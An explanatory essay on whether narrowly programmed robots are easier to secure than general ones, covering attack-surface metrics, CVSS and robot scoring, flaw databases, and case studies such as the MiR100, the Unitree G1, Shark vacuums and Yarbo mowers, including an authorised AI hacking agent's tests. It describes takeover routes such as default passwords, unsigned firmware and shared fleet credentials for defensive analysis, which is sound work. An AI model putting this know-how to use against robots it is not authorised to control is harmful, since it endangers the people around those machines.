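# Capability and controllability in narrowly and generally programmed robots

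## What makes a robot narrow or general, and what control over it means

The robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot, roughly, as a programmed machine with some autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. Self-navigating vacuum cleaners, welding arms in car plants and walking humanoids all fit this definition, but they differ in how many things people can get them to do. This matters for security, because anyone who breaks into a robot gains the use of a machine that moves and often has cameras and microphones. Intuitively, a robot with fewer jobs is less useful but easier to keep out of the wrong hands. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, gave the usual reason in *Securing The Robots* (2018), where he said that a robot that performs very limited tasks should arguably be more secure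 than a general-purpose one "due to the smaller footprint of code".

The reasoning goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asked designers to keep protection mechanisms as simple and small as possible, a rule they called economy of mechanism. An error that opens an unintended way into a system causes no trouble in everyday use, so nobody notices it without looking for it. That can mean reading the code line by line, which people can do only for a small program.

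Curran offered the point tentatively, and some of what he said counts against it. He said that industrial arms rarely run Linux and mostly run firmware (the built-in software that runs a device's hardware) written for their particular processors. But he also said that nearly all the limited-function devices that homes and offices connect to their networks use Linux and carry a small web server. If he is right about both, a device with a narrower job than an industrial arm may well contain more code.

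### Four senses of "general"

People call a robot general because of its body, its sensors and connections, its computer, or the range of behaviours it accepts. A design can be general in one of these respects and narrow in the others.

A robot's body is general when it can reach far, lift heavy loads, travel, or take different tools. ISO calls the tool at the end of an arm an end-effector and gives a gripper, a welding gun and a spray gun as examples. Changing the end-effector lets the same arm do a different job. *Rogue Robots* (2017), a security study of industrial arms released through the Black Hat conference, mentions welding, packaging, food processing and die casting among their uses. The ISO definition of an industrial robot, which the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) also uses in *Industrial Robots*, distinguishes changes to a robot's software from changes to its body.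 A robot is "reprogrammable" if users can change its motions without altering the machine, and "multipurpose" if they can adapt it to a new application by altering the machine.

A robot's sensors and connections determine what it can learn about its surroundings and who can reach it remotely. A robot vacuum needs few of either to pick up dust, but manufacturers add cameras, microphones, Bluetooth and internet links for convenience. At the DEF CON 32 security conference, Giese and Luedtke showed that an outsider could hijack Ecovacs home robots over Bluetooth and switch on their cameras and microphones (recounted in Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo et al., 2026, *Cybersecurity AI*).

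A robot's computer may be a single small chip with one program on it, or one that could run almost any program. The choice depends more on price and engineering convenience than on the robot's job. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a window-cleaning robot with the first kind of computer and a lawn mower that runs a full Linux system.

The last property, the range of behaviours, describes the user-facing software. A narrowly programmed robot offers a short, fixed list of behaviours with few settings, while a generally programmed robot accepts new ones as programs, apps or plain-language instructions.

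A vacuum cleaner, a welding arm and a humanoid show that a robot can be general in one respect and narrow in another. The vacuum has a weak body and few behaviours, but it may carry a camera, a map of the home and a capable computer. The welding arm is fixed in place and senses little beyond its own joints, but it is very strong, and a programmer can give it any motion within its reach. ISO (2025), in a draft revision of its vocabulary, defines a humanoid as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. The humanoid has the most general body of the three, but its maker may sell it with only a walk and a few gestures.

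The humanoid does not fit the intuition well, because its capability extends far beyond the behaviours listed in its app. Capability here means what a robot can physically and computationally do, whether or not its maker intended it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes how an AI hacking agent took control of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Every unit of the model carried the same built-in encryption keys, which let the agent obtain root access, meaning unrestricted control of the computer's operating system. The agent then gained teleoperation, the real-time remote control of the robot's movements. Someone with that control can make the robot move in ways the app does not offer.

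### A ladder of programmability

A robot's range of behaviours is a matter of degree. The common arrangements fall into six levels, ranked by how much a user can add to what the maker supplied.

1. Fixed behaviour. The robot carries out one sequence. Older industrial vocabulary had a name for the pure case, the fixed sequence manipulator, whose motion pattern nobody could change without altering the machine itself.
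2. Adjustable settings. The user picks values that the maker has listed in advance, such as a schedule, a cleaning mode or a boundary. The cloud service behind the HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner described the whole robot in 34 data fields, of which a remote user could write 18, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues.
3. Taught positions. A worker leads the arm by hand through the points it should visit, or drives it there with a hand-held unit called a teach pendant, and the controller replays them. The ISO draft also counts programming on the pendant without moving the arm, and methods that work out positions from sensor data.
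4. A task language. A programmer writes the task program, which tells an industrial robot which movements and other actions to carry out, in a language such as RAPID, made by the robot manufacturer ABB. Maggi and Pogliani (2020), in *OTRazor*, report that overlooked design flaws in such languages can lead to vulnerable programs or hide malware.
5. Installable apps. The owner adds a packaged program that somebody else wrote, as on a phone, and need not understand how it works.
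6. Plain-language instructions. The user says what should happen, and a learned model turns the words and the sensor data into actions across many tasks. Robots of this kind are generalist robots, close to the sense in which Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, use the term.

How narrow or general a robot is depends on what its software accepts, which can be much more than its app displays. The Hypershell X, for example, is a wearable powered frame designed to do one thing, help people walk. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues took apart the code of its phone app and counted 177 commands in its Bluetooth protocol, some of which control the motors directly.

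People in different roles can also have different levels of control over the same robot. The ISO draft separates the task program, which the designated task programmer writes, from the control program, the built-in instructions that define what the robot can do and how it responds. Usually only the manufacturer can modify the control program after installation. In the 2021 edition, ISO defined the operator as the person who starts, monitors and stops the robot's intended operation. The December 2025 draft adds making "parameter and program changes", so the operator's job would also include altering what the robot does.

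### Control and how owners lose it

Controllability is how far authorised people can direct, predict, stop and correct a robot, and how far unauthorised people are prevented from doing so. Engineers of automated systems use the word in roughly the first sense. An ISO technical specification (2024) on the controllability of automated AI systems covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from one party to another and what resources the transfer takes. The second part of the definition is security, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined as the techniques that control who may "use or modify" a computer or the information in it.

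A design can make a robot easy for its owner to direct but fail to keep others out. *Introducing the Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (Mayoral Vilches, Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that the services on the UR3, a small factory arm from Universal Robots, required no login from anyone on the robot's internal network. Any stranger who connected to that network could therefore direct the arm as easily as its owner. The opposite failure is a robot locked so tightly that its owner cannot correct a fault without the maker. Predictability is a separate problem on the upper rungs, where, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a person may feel unsafe simply because they could not foresee how the robot would respond to a command.

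An authorised user can also misuse a generally programmed robot by asking it for something harmful. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem in general-purpose computers with remote users, where they thought the biggest complication for protection was that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". In a takeover, by contrast, an unauthorised person gains the power to command or change the robot.

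A takeover can start at any point where an outsider can send input to a robot or take data from it. The robot's attack surface is all of these points, weighted by what each gives access to. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues state a simpler version in their 2018 framework, that more open network ports mean a bigger attack surface. But counting ports alone is misleading, because one port that grants root access matters more than a dozen that report the battery level. The weighting also makes sense of a remark by Sinha and colleagues that the attack surface of generalist robots "scales with their skill repertoire". A new skill need not add a new way in, since the robot may take every instruction through the same microphone, but it lets an outsider do more through that microphone.

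An intruder who gains access to a robot can change it at different depths. Malicious reprogramming gives the robot a new task or program through a feature made for programming it. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' methods, documents malicious reprogramming of the industrial controllers that run pumps and valves. Its entry *Modify Program* (2021, since updated) describes a 2026 campaign in which the group CyberAv3ngers altered controllers' running programs with the manufacturers' commercial programming software. Those controllers were not robots, but a robot on the fourth rung has a comparable programming feature and needs it for its daily work.

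Overwriting replaces the robot's firmware, settings or model weights (the numbers that make up a learned model), so the change outlasts a restart. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Firmware* (2026) explains that intruders can use the built-in update function, so here too the route is often a legitimate one. Because firmware runs at such a low level, a malicious version may give intruders root access, according to the catalogue's older entry on system firmware. The catalogue also describes how attackers on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 overwrote the firmware of communication gateways to disable them, and how attackers in Poland in 2025 corrupted the firmware of remote control units, which then rebooted repeatedly. An operator who spots a bad task program can delete it, but bad firmware runs beneath the tools the operator would use to look for it and may disable them.

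Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege to guard against either kind of damage: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. In a robot, the program that answers the phone app could not replace firmware, and a visiting technician's account would expire. The principle is mainly meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and does little to keep an intruder out. It also leaves a reviewer with fewer programs to examine.

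### Counting and scoring flaws

Security researchers keep track of individual flaws with two instruments that a reader will meet constantly. A CVE number (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for one known flaw, so that everybody can be sure they are discussing the same one. It measures nothing. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, gives a flaw a severity from 0 to 10, and scores of 9 and above count as critical. In version 3.1 the base score adds two parts. One reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw: from how far away, with what difficulty, with what prior privileges, and with or without a user's help. The other is impact, which for a flaw whose effects stay within the faulty component is

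6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],

where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set at 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

The CVSS formula does not account for a robot's mass or speed, or for the number of machines affected. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who scored their own findings, gave 9.1 both to the window-cleaning robot's acceptance of any Bluetooth connection and to the default administrator credentials on the lawn mower maker's message server. The Bluetooth flaw exposes one robot to people within perhaps 70 metres, while the server flaw gave access to 267 connected mowers at once. CVSS version 4.0 added optional ratings for human safety, but a base score alone is still a poor guide to what a hacked robot could do.

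Counts of known security flaws depend on who has looked for them. In 2018, Mayoral Vilches and colleagues cited industry figures in which 70.8% of security researchers worked mainly on websites and 2.6% on internet-connected devices, with no figure for robots. A simple robot with no CVE numbers may be secure, or nobody may have examined it.

### Two claims to test

Curran's argument about code supports only the claim that narrowly programmed robots are harder to take over. People who find the intuition attractive usually also believe that such robots do less harm once taken over. One claim can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

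Whether narrow robots are harder to take over depends on their connections and computers, so a fair test would hold these constant while varying the range of behaviours. Manufacturers occasionally create the right conditions by accident. New Equipment Digest reported that Rethink Robotics had patched weaknesses that the security firm IOActive found in its Baxter and Sawyer arms, but that the company described two of them as intentional in the research and educational versions. This means that nearly the same arm is sold at two levels of openness. Comparisons between a mower and a humanoid are much harder to interpret because almost everything about them differs.

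The harm depends mostly on the robot's body, its sensors and whatever else it can reach. Curran thought hacked robots are frightening because they can move, but judged that home robots up to then, with their limited functions, posed little threat beyond their connection to the outside world. The G1 case suggests that a short list of functions limits harm only while the software enforcing it remains in control. The robot must therefore also have modest physical abilities, or be subject to some limit that an intruder can't change. Even a robot with modest physical abilities can be dangerous in the wrong place. The window cleaner does only one task, but it holds itself to the glass by suction, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that a stranger within Bluetooth range could switch the suction off while it is up there.

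## Listing the ways in and estimating the harm of a takeover

Testing either claim about narrow robots first requires a list of the ways into a particular machine. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) shows how to draw up such a list for ordinary software and how to put numbers on it. Manadhata and Wing wanted to tell whether one version of a program was more secure than another. They measured how much each version gave an attacker to work with, rather than counting programming errors or published flaw reports.

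### Weighing each way in

An attacker connects to a program through a channel, such as a network socket, invokes one of its methods (the functions it offers to other programs) and sends it data, such as a string of text. Manadhata and Wing therefore sort everything an outsider can use into channels, methods and data items. They leave out code that no outsider can reach, even if it is badly written.

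The items on the list do not all matter equally. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, the journal version of the work, weight each one by the ratio of its damage potential to the effort of reaching it. They judge the damage potential of a method by the privileges it runs with, that of a channel by its protocol and that of a data item by its type. They judge effort by the access rights an attacker must first acquire. The attack surface is then three sums, one each for methods, channels and data items:

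Σ (damage potential ÷ effort)

Suppose an update service runs with root access and accepts files from anyone on the network. With invented values of 5 for damage and 1 for effort, it adds 5 to the sum for methods. If the maker restricts it to technicians with a login, and that raises the effort to 4, the service adds only 1.25, although it can do exactly as much as before. The three sums do not always give a clear ranking of two systems, because one may have the larger sum for methods and the other for data. A buyer must then decide which matters more.

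Manadhata and Wing tried the measure on mail and file-transfer servers, where they estimated damage by the privileges an attacker could gain on the computer. By that standard, root access to a toy robot is as bad as root access to one as heavy as a car. A reviewer of robots also has to consider what the robot could do to the people and things around it.

### Estimating chance and harm separately

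A simple sum takes this into account:

expected harm = Σ over entry points of (chance of takeover) × (harm it allows)

The chance is the probability that an intruder takes over the robot through that entry point before any other, within a period such as a year. Only the first way in counts, so that no takeover is added to the sum twice. The harm is the average damage that follows, measured in any unit the reviewer can apply to every entry point, such as injuries, money or days without deliveries.

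It is better to estimate the chance and the harm of a takeover separately for each entry point than to record a general impression of its risk, because the two estimates need different evidence. The chance depends on passwords, radio range and who walks past the robot, and a security tester can investigate most of that. The harm depends on weight, speed, cargo and the number of robots behind the same login, which a safety engineer or a ward nurse may know better. The remedies also differ, since a login lowers the chance and a slower motor lowers the harm. A reviewer with only a general impression may also be tempted to assume that nobody would attack a machine that looks harmless.

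The chance of a takeover and the harm it would do influence each other, because attackers choose their targets. A drawer full of opioids makes a delivery robot worth attacking, so a reviewer should reconsider the chance after estimating the harm. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021) propose using game theory for this in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*. The attacker and the defender each choose with the other's choice in mind, and the analyst looks for a pair of choices that neither side could improve on alone. The analyst can then predict an attack instead of guessing its probability, but must still guess what the attacker wants.

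### The ways into a hospital delivery robot

A wheeled hospital robot that carries medicines and blood samples in a locked drawer is narrowly programmed if its software only lets staff send it to a ward, call it back and open the drawer. An outsider could still try to get in through its radio links, cloud account, phone app, service port, update channel, staff screen, sensors or suppliers. Much of the evidence on what access such entry points give comes from the MiR100, a wheeled transport robot made by Mobile Industrial Robots. In 2020 Alias Robotics, a Spanish robot security company, published a batch of flaws in it.

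The MiR100's radio links reached nearly every part of the robot, when they should have reached only the part that receives delivery orders. The robot ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot, and the maker had published the default password in its user guides, according to GCVE, a public catalogue of flaw records. Zhu and colleagues explain that nothing inside the robot separated the hotspot from the other devices. One of these was the safety controller, a separate computer that cuts power to the motors when the laser scanners detect something too close, and it also still had its default password. An intruder could have disabled the emergency stop and made the robot keep driving towards people it had detected. The robot would still have navigated as usual, according to GCVE, so the change would have been hard to notice before an accident. The maker has since fixed the flaw.

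The cloud account gives access to every robot registered to it, and sometimes to other people's. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a researcher who found that the digital certificate inside one Shark vacuum cleaner could command other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region. He took over a second vacuum he had bought for the test. On models with the hardware, he could access the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. In one day he saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in that region. SharkNinja fixed the problem on its own servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install. A cloud connection can therefore increase the harm of a takeover and also shorten the time during which one is possible.

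In a hospital, the harm from a takeover through the cloud also grows faster than the number of robots stopped. If an intruder stops one robot out of twenty, a porter can carry the medicine instead. If all twenty stop on the same night, there may not be enough porters, and the harm would then be more than twenty times as great.

A phone app can give an attacker more access than its buttons offer, because makers sometimes build passwords into their apps and anyone who downloads such an app can extract them. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) discusses the window cleaner, lawn mower and powered exoskeleton that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested. Their AI agent found credentials in phone apps, configuration files and copies of the software's memory. The exoskeleton credentials included administrator passwords for the maker's databases. Modern Robotics gives another example, the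 Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. Someone with a modified app could join a live session alongside the real operator without being noticed, and Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

One way into a robot is the service port that technicians use to diagnose faults. Zhu and colleagues say that robots too often have exposed network or USB ports, a particular problem for those that move around with few people watching. GCVE records that the exposed wired ports on the MiR100 gave access to its control software, and through it to the whole robot. In a hospital corridor, an attacker may need only a few minutes alone with the robot. A service interface can also be on the network. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* reports a 2026 flaw in the management interface of Universal Robots' cobots, which are arms made to work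 near people without a fence. If the owner had switched the interface on, anyone who could reach it could run commands on the controller's operating system without logging in. The company has released a patch, which owners need to install.

The update channel gives an intruder the widest access, since its purpose is to replace the robot's software. According to IOActive, the window-cleaning robot accepted new firmware without checking a cryptographic signature. The exoskeleton's firmware files carried only checksums, which reveal accidental damage but can be recalculated by anyone who alters a file. Through a channel like that, an intruder could remove a delivery robot's speed limits and delete its logs, and restarting the robot would not restore them.

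The staff screen matters because it takes little skill to use. According to GCVE (2020), the MiR100's dashboard had default user names and passwords that let even beginners steer the robot, and the same credentials helped open its database, which held indoor maps. From the maps and delivery records of a hospital robot, a thief could work out where and when the pharmacy sends its controlled drugs.

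Sensors take in signals from anyone near enough. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of attacks on humanoid robots, cites an experiment on the laser distance sensors of autonomous vehicles. The attackers removed about 90% of the target obstacles from the sensor's data, with a success rate of 92.7%. In another experiment, researchers eavesdropped with a robot vacuum's laser sensor by picking up the vibrations that speech causes in nearby objects. Neither attack is a takeover, because the attacker can't command the robot, but the first could cause a collision.

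A robot can inherit flaws from a base made by another company. Radical Notion's *uvd-robots uvd robots Vulnerabilities*, a page on a site that collects flaw records, lists MiR flaws against a product of UVD Robots, a maker of disinfection robots, presumably because the two share a base. A hospital that avoided one brand because of its record could still buy a robot with the same flaws from another.

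A reviewer should also note which entry points share a password, a network or a supplier. Suppose one intruder in ten would get past the MiR100's hotspot password, and one in ten past the password on its safety controller. If the two chances were independent, one in a hundred would get past both. But someone who finds the first password in a manual will probably look for the second the same way, so the true figure is closer to one in ten.

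Once the list is complete, a reviewer can compare a narrow version of this robot with a more general one by adding any new entry points and revising the estimates of how likely a takeover is and how much harm it would do.

### Scoring whole robots

Surve and colleagues tried to measure the security of a whole humanoid robot with a single number. They selected 89 papers from 530 search results and identified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences in them. They sorted these into seven layers: the physical machine, sensing, data processing, middleware (the software that carries messages between a robot's programs), decision-making, applications and social interaction.

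They gave each attack a severity, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An impact of 0.2 means a brief disruption, 0.8 a risk to people or property and 1 a catastrophe. An attack that cannot apply to a given robot gets a severity of zero. They then filled in a table of 39 rows and 35 columns with their estimates of how well each defence works against each attack, and multiplied each estimate by how fully the maker has implemented the defence. If e stands for this product, the coverage of an attack is

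coverage = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e₃₅),

and the robot's score is the average coverage of all the attacks, weighted by severity. Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, scored 79.5%. The G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid, scored 48.9%, and SoftBank's social robot Pepper 39.9%.

The coverage formula treats the defences as independent, so many weak ones together give high coverage. A defence that stops a quarter of attacks and is half implemented has an e of 0.125, and ten of these give 74% coverage. If they all fail under the same conditions, as two default passwords from the same manuals might, the real coverage is much closer to 12.5%.

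The researchers also worked from datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario, without testing the robots. A datasheet may list encryption as a feature but is unlikely to mention that every unit has the same keys, as is the case with the G1. To allow for uncertain inputs, they recalculated the scores 1,000 times while varying the inputs at random by up to 25%, and the results moved by only about 3 to 4 points. But random errors in so many inputs largely cancel out, so this check doesn't account for errors that always go the same way, such as those from trusting what makers write about their own products.

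The main problem with using the score to compare narrow and general robots is that it leaves out the size of the attack surface. An attack's likelihood times its impact, reduced by whatever the defences cover, is its expected harm. Adding this up over all the attacks would give a total much like the sum above, but the score divides by total severity and so gives only a proportion. For example, if a complex robot faces attacks with a total severity of 10 and scores 80%, it is left with 2 units of risk. If a simple robot faces a total severity of 2 and scores 40%, it is left with 1.2 units, which is less risk despite half the score.

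Surve and colleagues warn of the opposite distortion, in which a less capable robot scores higher merely because it lacks a vulnerable part. Either distortion can occur, depending on whether the missing part would have been well or badly defended. They recommend comparing totals only between humanoids with similar capabilities, and consider the method most useful for finding the weak layers of a single robot.

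CVSS scores rate one flaw at a time and do not reflect what a robot can physically do. The default password on the MiR100's safety controller scores 9.8, the same as the flaw in the Universal Robots management interface.

In 2018 IOActive contributed to the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System, which extends CVSS to include a flaw's effect on people's safety, the robot's surroundings and the consequences for connected physical systems. A flaw in the delivery robot's brakes could then rank higher on a busy ward than in an empty storeroom. This brings the score closer to the harm side of the sum, but a reviewer filling in the sum still needs the separate ratings behind the score. The system also covers only flaws that somebody has found.

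### What a count of known flaws measures

The largest recent collection of such flaws comes from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON security conference. Researchers at the security firm VicOne organise its events, according to its entry on the hacking competition site CTFtime. On 2 December 2026 the group opened a database of publicly known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them, and Modern Robotics reported its first analysis. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79.1%) described flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 required someone to touch the hardware.

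Of the 255 records specific to robots, 167 described flaws that an attacker could use over a network without a login or any action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had proved such attacks.

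These figures help decide where to look first, and they support putting radio links and cloud accounts at the top of the delivery robot's list. They are less reliable as a description of robots in general. A maker may repair a flaw without announcing it, so a missing confirmation does not prove that the flaw is still open. Researchers may also have found only 8 hardware flaws partly because testing hardware means buying a robot and opening it, while a network service can be tested from a desk.

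The number of known flaws in a robot is the number it has multiplied by the share people have found, and that share varies widely. Suppose a simple robot has 100 flaws, of which researchers have found 10%, and a humanoid has 50, of which they have found 80%. The public record will show 10 flaws for the simple robot and 40 for the humanoid.

The MiR100 entered the catalogues this way. Its flaws were all listed on 24 June 2020 because one company had examined it, but the robot was no safer the day before. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* reports that many other flaws never get a CVE number. Manufacturers also influence the count. Modern Robotics reports that Unitree paid $6,700 to a researcher who found a way to take over the G1 by Bluetooth. According to IOActive, the exoskeleton maker Hypershell told testers that it was not pursuing vulnerability reports. Researchers therefore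 have more reason to examine Unitree's next robot than Hypershell's, so the more cooperative company may end up with the longer list of known flaws.

AI tools are making the counts even harder to interpret. The German router maker Fritz! recently ran AI models over its own operating system and got about 5,000 findings. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026) comments that this number "mainly measures search intensity", since the company has not published how many it has confirmed. It also cites a comparison in which three AI models agreed on only one of 121 results. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI fabricated 54 of 55 CVE records from a single source. The fabricated records still reached the US government's official database.

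Even an accurate count of security flaws may be a poor guide to who gets attacked. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* covers an investigation of 236 companies that supply water utilities. Unitronics had only two relevant security advisories, yet between November 2023 and January 2024 attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers by exploiting default or missing passwords. Advantech had more critical flaws than any other supplier, but none appeared in the government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited.

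Flaw counts are comparable when the same testers spend the same effort on each robot. The tests IOActive describes came close to this. The AI agent started with only the product name and access to each of three robots, and it found 38 flaws in total, 16 of them critical. But each robot was built for a single job, so the tests cannot show whether a generally programmed robot would have done better or worse.

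## Checking whether a single-purpose robot is easier to protect

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested three robots for their March 2026 paper. Each robot does one job, but their computers differ greatly. If simpler computers made robots more secure, the robot with the simplest computer should have been the hardest to take over.

### Three robots and their computers

The Hookii Neomow lawn mower has the most general computer. It runs Debian, a full version of Linux that is also used on servers and desktop machines. On top of Debian it runs ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is middleware, not an operating system, and passes messages between programs. One program reads the laser scanner and publishes the distances under an agreed name, and any program that subscribes to that name receives them. Developers can add a program without rewriting the others, which is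 why research robots, warehouse vehicles and humanoids use ROS 2 too. Logins and encryption for these messages are optional. The mower also has Wi-Fi, a mobile-phone modem, a camera, GPS and a laser scanner that maps the garden in three dimensions.

The Hypershell X exoskeleton has a main board and two motor controllers, each built around a microcontroller, a cheap chip that combines a processor with memory and usually runs one program. The HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner has a single microcontroller with a Bluetooth radio and can reach the internet only through the owner's phone.

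The researchers' AI agent started with only a product name. It looked for network connections and radio links, probed them for weaknesses and, where it could, built a working attack to confirm its findings. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud servers.

The three tests took about 7 hours of active work in total, or about 3 hours with three agents running at once. The researchers estimated that human experts would have needed 33 hours, but they describe their times as approximate rather than controlled measurements. They report that an outside team examining the exoskeleton under human direction got similar results in about 5 hours. By either method, a maker can't count on an unfamiliar design to keep people out for long.

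The agent and its supervisors found 38 flaws, which the researchers scored themselves.

| Robot | Computer | Flaws | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii mower | Full Linux system with ROS 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | Three microcontrollers | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| HOBOT window cleaner | One microcontroller | 17 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The simpler the computer, the more flaws the robot had, which is the opposite of what you would expect from Curran's argument about code. But with only three robots, this order would occur by chance one time in six even if flaws were unrelated to the computer. The order also changes if only critical flaws are counted, with the window cleaner doing best, just ahead of the mower.

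The totals depend on how finely the testers divided up each problem. The mower had a debugging service, meant for developers, that gave anyone on the same network root access to everything on the robot, and this counts as one flaw. The window cleaner's missing Bluetooth login led to several entries, including separate ones for accepting connections from strangers, obeying their commands and letting them copy stored data. Seven of the window cleaner's 17 flaws are in the phone app, the cloud service or the maker's download site, not in the robot. The 17 include a debugging port that the researchers assumed was open because that is the chip's default setting, and a leak of a different company's data that the agent saw once and could not reproduce.

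Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells a protective product for robots, and one works for IOActive, which sells security assessments. They conclude that robots need a new generation of AI defences. Their commercial interests could have influenced which findings they counted and how severely they scored them. They are less likely to have reported flaws that do not exist, since they confirmed most of the flaws by testing, although they identified two of the exoskeleton's flaws only by reading its app's code.

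A single example is enough to show that a robot with one job and one small chip can be easy to take over, but a sample of three can't show that simple robots are less secure than complex ones.

### Missing logins, unsigned updates and shared credentials

All three robots accepted commands or connections from people who had not logged in. On the window cleaner, the agent got 16 commands to work, including ones for movement, the water spray and a factory reset. Each command carried only a checksum, which does not prevent forgery. The exoskeleton's software included a pairing secret, but according to the app's code, the secret was the motor's version field, which the maker's server would give to any logged-in user for anyone's exoskeleton.

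The missing login can also keep the owner out, because the window cleaner accepts only one Bluetooth connection at a time. A stranger who connects first prevents the owner from steering or stopping it, even if the stranger sends no commands.

Neither the exoskeleton nor the window cleaner required a signature to prove that new firmware came from the maker. The window cleaner accepted firmware data from anyone within Bluetooth range, though the researchers sent it only harmless test files. The researchers list no such flaw for the mower, but someone with root access could replace its software.

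The mower's worst problem for other owners was a shared fleet credential, one password or key used by every robot of a model. Each Hookii mower stored the same password for the maker's message server, which passes data between robots and phone apps. The agent copied that password from the test mower and, with the server's default administrator password, could send commands to any of the 267 connected mowers.

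A shared credential also raises each owner's chance of being attacked. Suppose that every owner has a 1% chance of letting an intruder copy the password from their mower, and that these chances are independent. With separate passwords, each mower's risk stays at 1%. With a shared one, an intruder needs only the least careful of the 267 owners, and the chance that at least one of them slips is

1 − 0.99²⁶⁷ ≈ 93%.

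None of these three causes comes from a robot being general. A window-cleaning robot needs a login as much as a humanoid does, and whether each unit gets its own password depends on how the factory sets up its products. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for small protection mechanisms does not help when the mechanism is missing, and a short program can lack a login as easily as a long one.

More general robots have the same gaps. In 2017, IOActive assessed more than a dozen robots, including humanoids and factory arms, from makers such as SoftBank, UBTECH and Rethink Robotics. It found nearly 50 flaws, among them network services that required no login, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates.

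The mower's general-purpose computer did add some flaws. It ran outdated Linux components, one with a publicly known security hole, and let any program on the robot change important system files. The researchers scored these flaws at 7.2 and 6.5, compared with 10 for the debugging service. That service also depends on a full operating system, but the maker could have switched it off before selling the mower. None of the nine flaws was in ROS 2.

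### The same causes in larger fleets

In May 2026 the security researcher Andreas Makris disclosed flaws in the yard robots of another company, Yarbo. The robots weigh more than 200 pounds (about 90 kg) and cost about $5,000, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. With different attachments they mow lawns, blow leaves or clear snow. They all run Linux and had the same root password.

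Yarbo's owners could not fix this themselves. Information Age's *Hacker hijacks robotic lawnmowers across the world* reports that if an owner changed the password, the next firmware update changed it back. The flaw record *CVE-2026-7413* describes an undocumented service that let anyone with the password log in remotely with root access. The robot restored this service during normal start-up. The phone apps had a second credential shared by all users, which, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-10557*, gave access to live data from the entire global fleet. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026) that an attacker might be able to send operating commands to the fleet.

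Yarbo first told Makris that the remote access was deliberate and helped it solve customers' mechanical and software problems. A technician who can log in from an office may save the owner a repair visit. But remote support does not require the same password on every robot, or access that the owner cannot see or refuse.

After Makris published his findings, Yarbo (2026) co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann wrote that the "core technical findings are accurate" and that the company's first response had not reflected how serious they were. The company switched off the remote connections, reset the root passwords and promised to log future staff sessions and require the owner's permission for them. In a later update, Yarbo reported that it had removed the shared credentials from the firmware and the app, given each robot its own certificate, and limited users to robots they own or have permission to use.

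Kohlmann disputed part of the report. The robots monitored certain files and restored them if someone deleted them, and he wrote that this was meant to prevent accidental damage, not to keep remote access open. That may well have been the intention, but an owner who tried to remove the remote access would still have had trouble keeping it off, and Yarbo acknowledged that this could damage trust.

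Even an expert owner had little protection. SlashGear describes a retired Microsoft network architect who had put his Yarbo on a separate guest network with his own filters. The robot still exposed where he lived, and a reporter from The Verge, working with Makris, went to his home.

Each Shark vacuum, by contrast, had its own certificate. But the maker, SharkNinja, had not limited what some of these certificates allowed, so a copy of one worked much like a shared fleet credential within its cloud region. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes a security tester who called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The server checked which vacuum was connecting, but not whether that vacuum was allowed to command another one.

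The Hacker News' *Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) adds that the vacuum the researcher took over had newer firmware and a correctly limited certificate, which couldn't be used against other vacuums. An older vacuum's certificate still worked against it. The researcher, who publishes as tokay0, thinks SharkNinja corrected the permissions for newer products but never went back to the older ones. Amazon, which runs the cloud service, offers an automatic check that flags overly broad permissions like these as critical.

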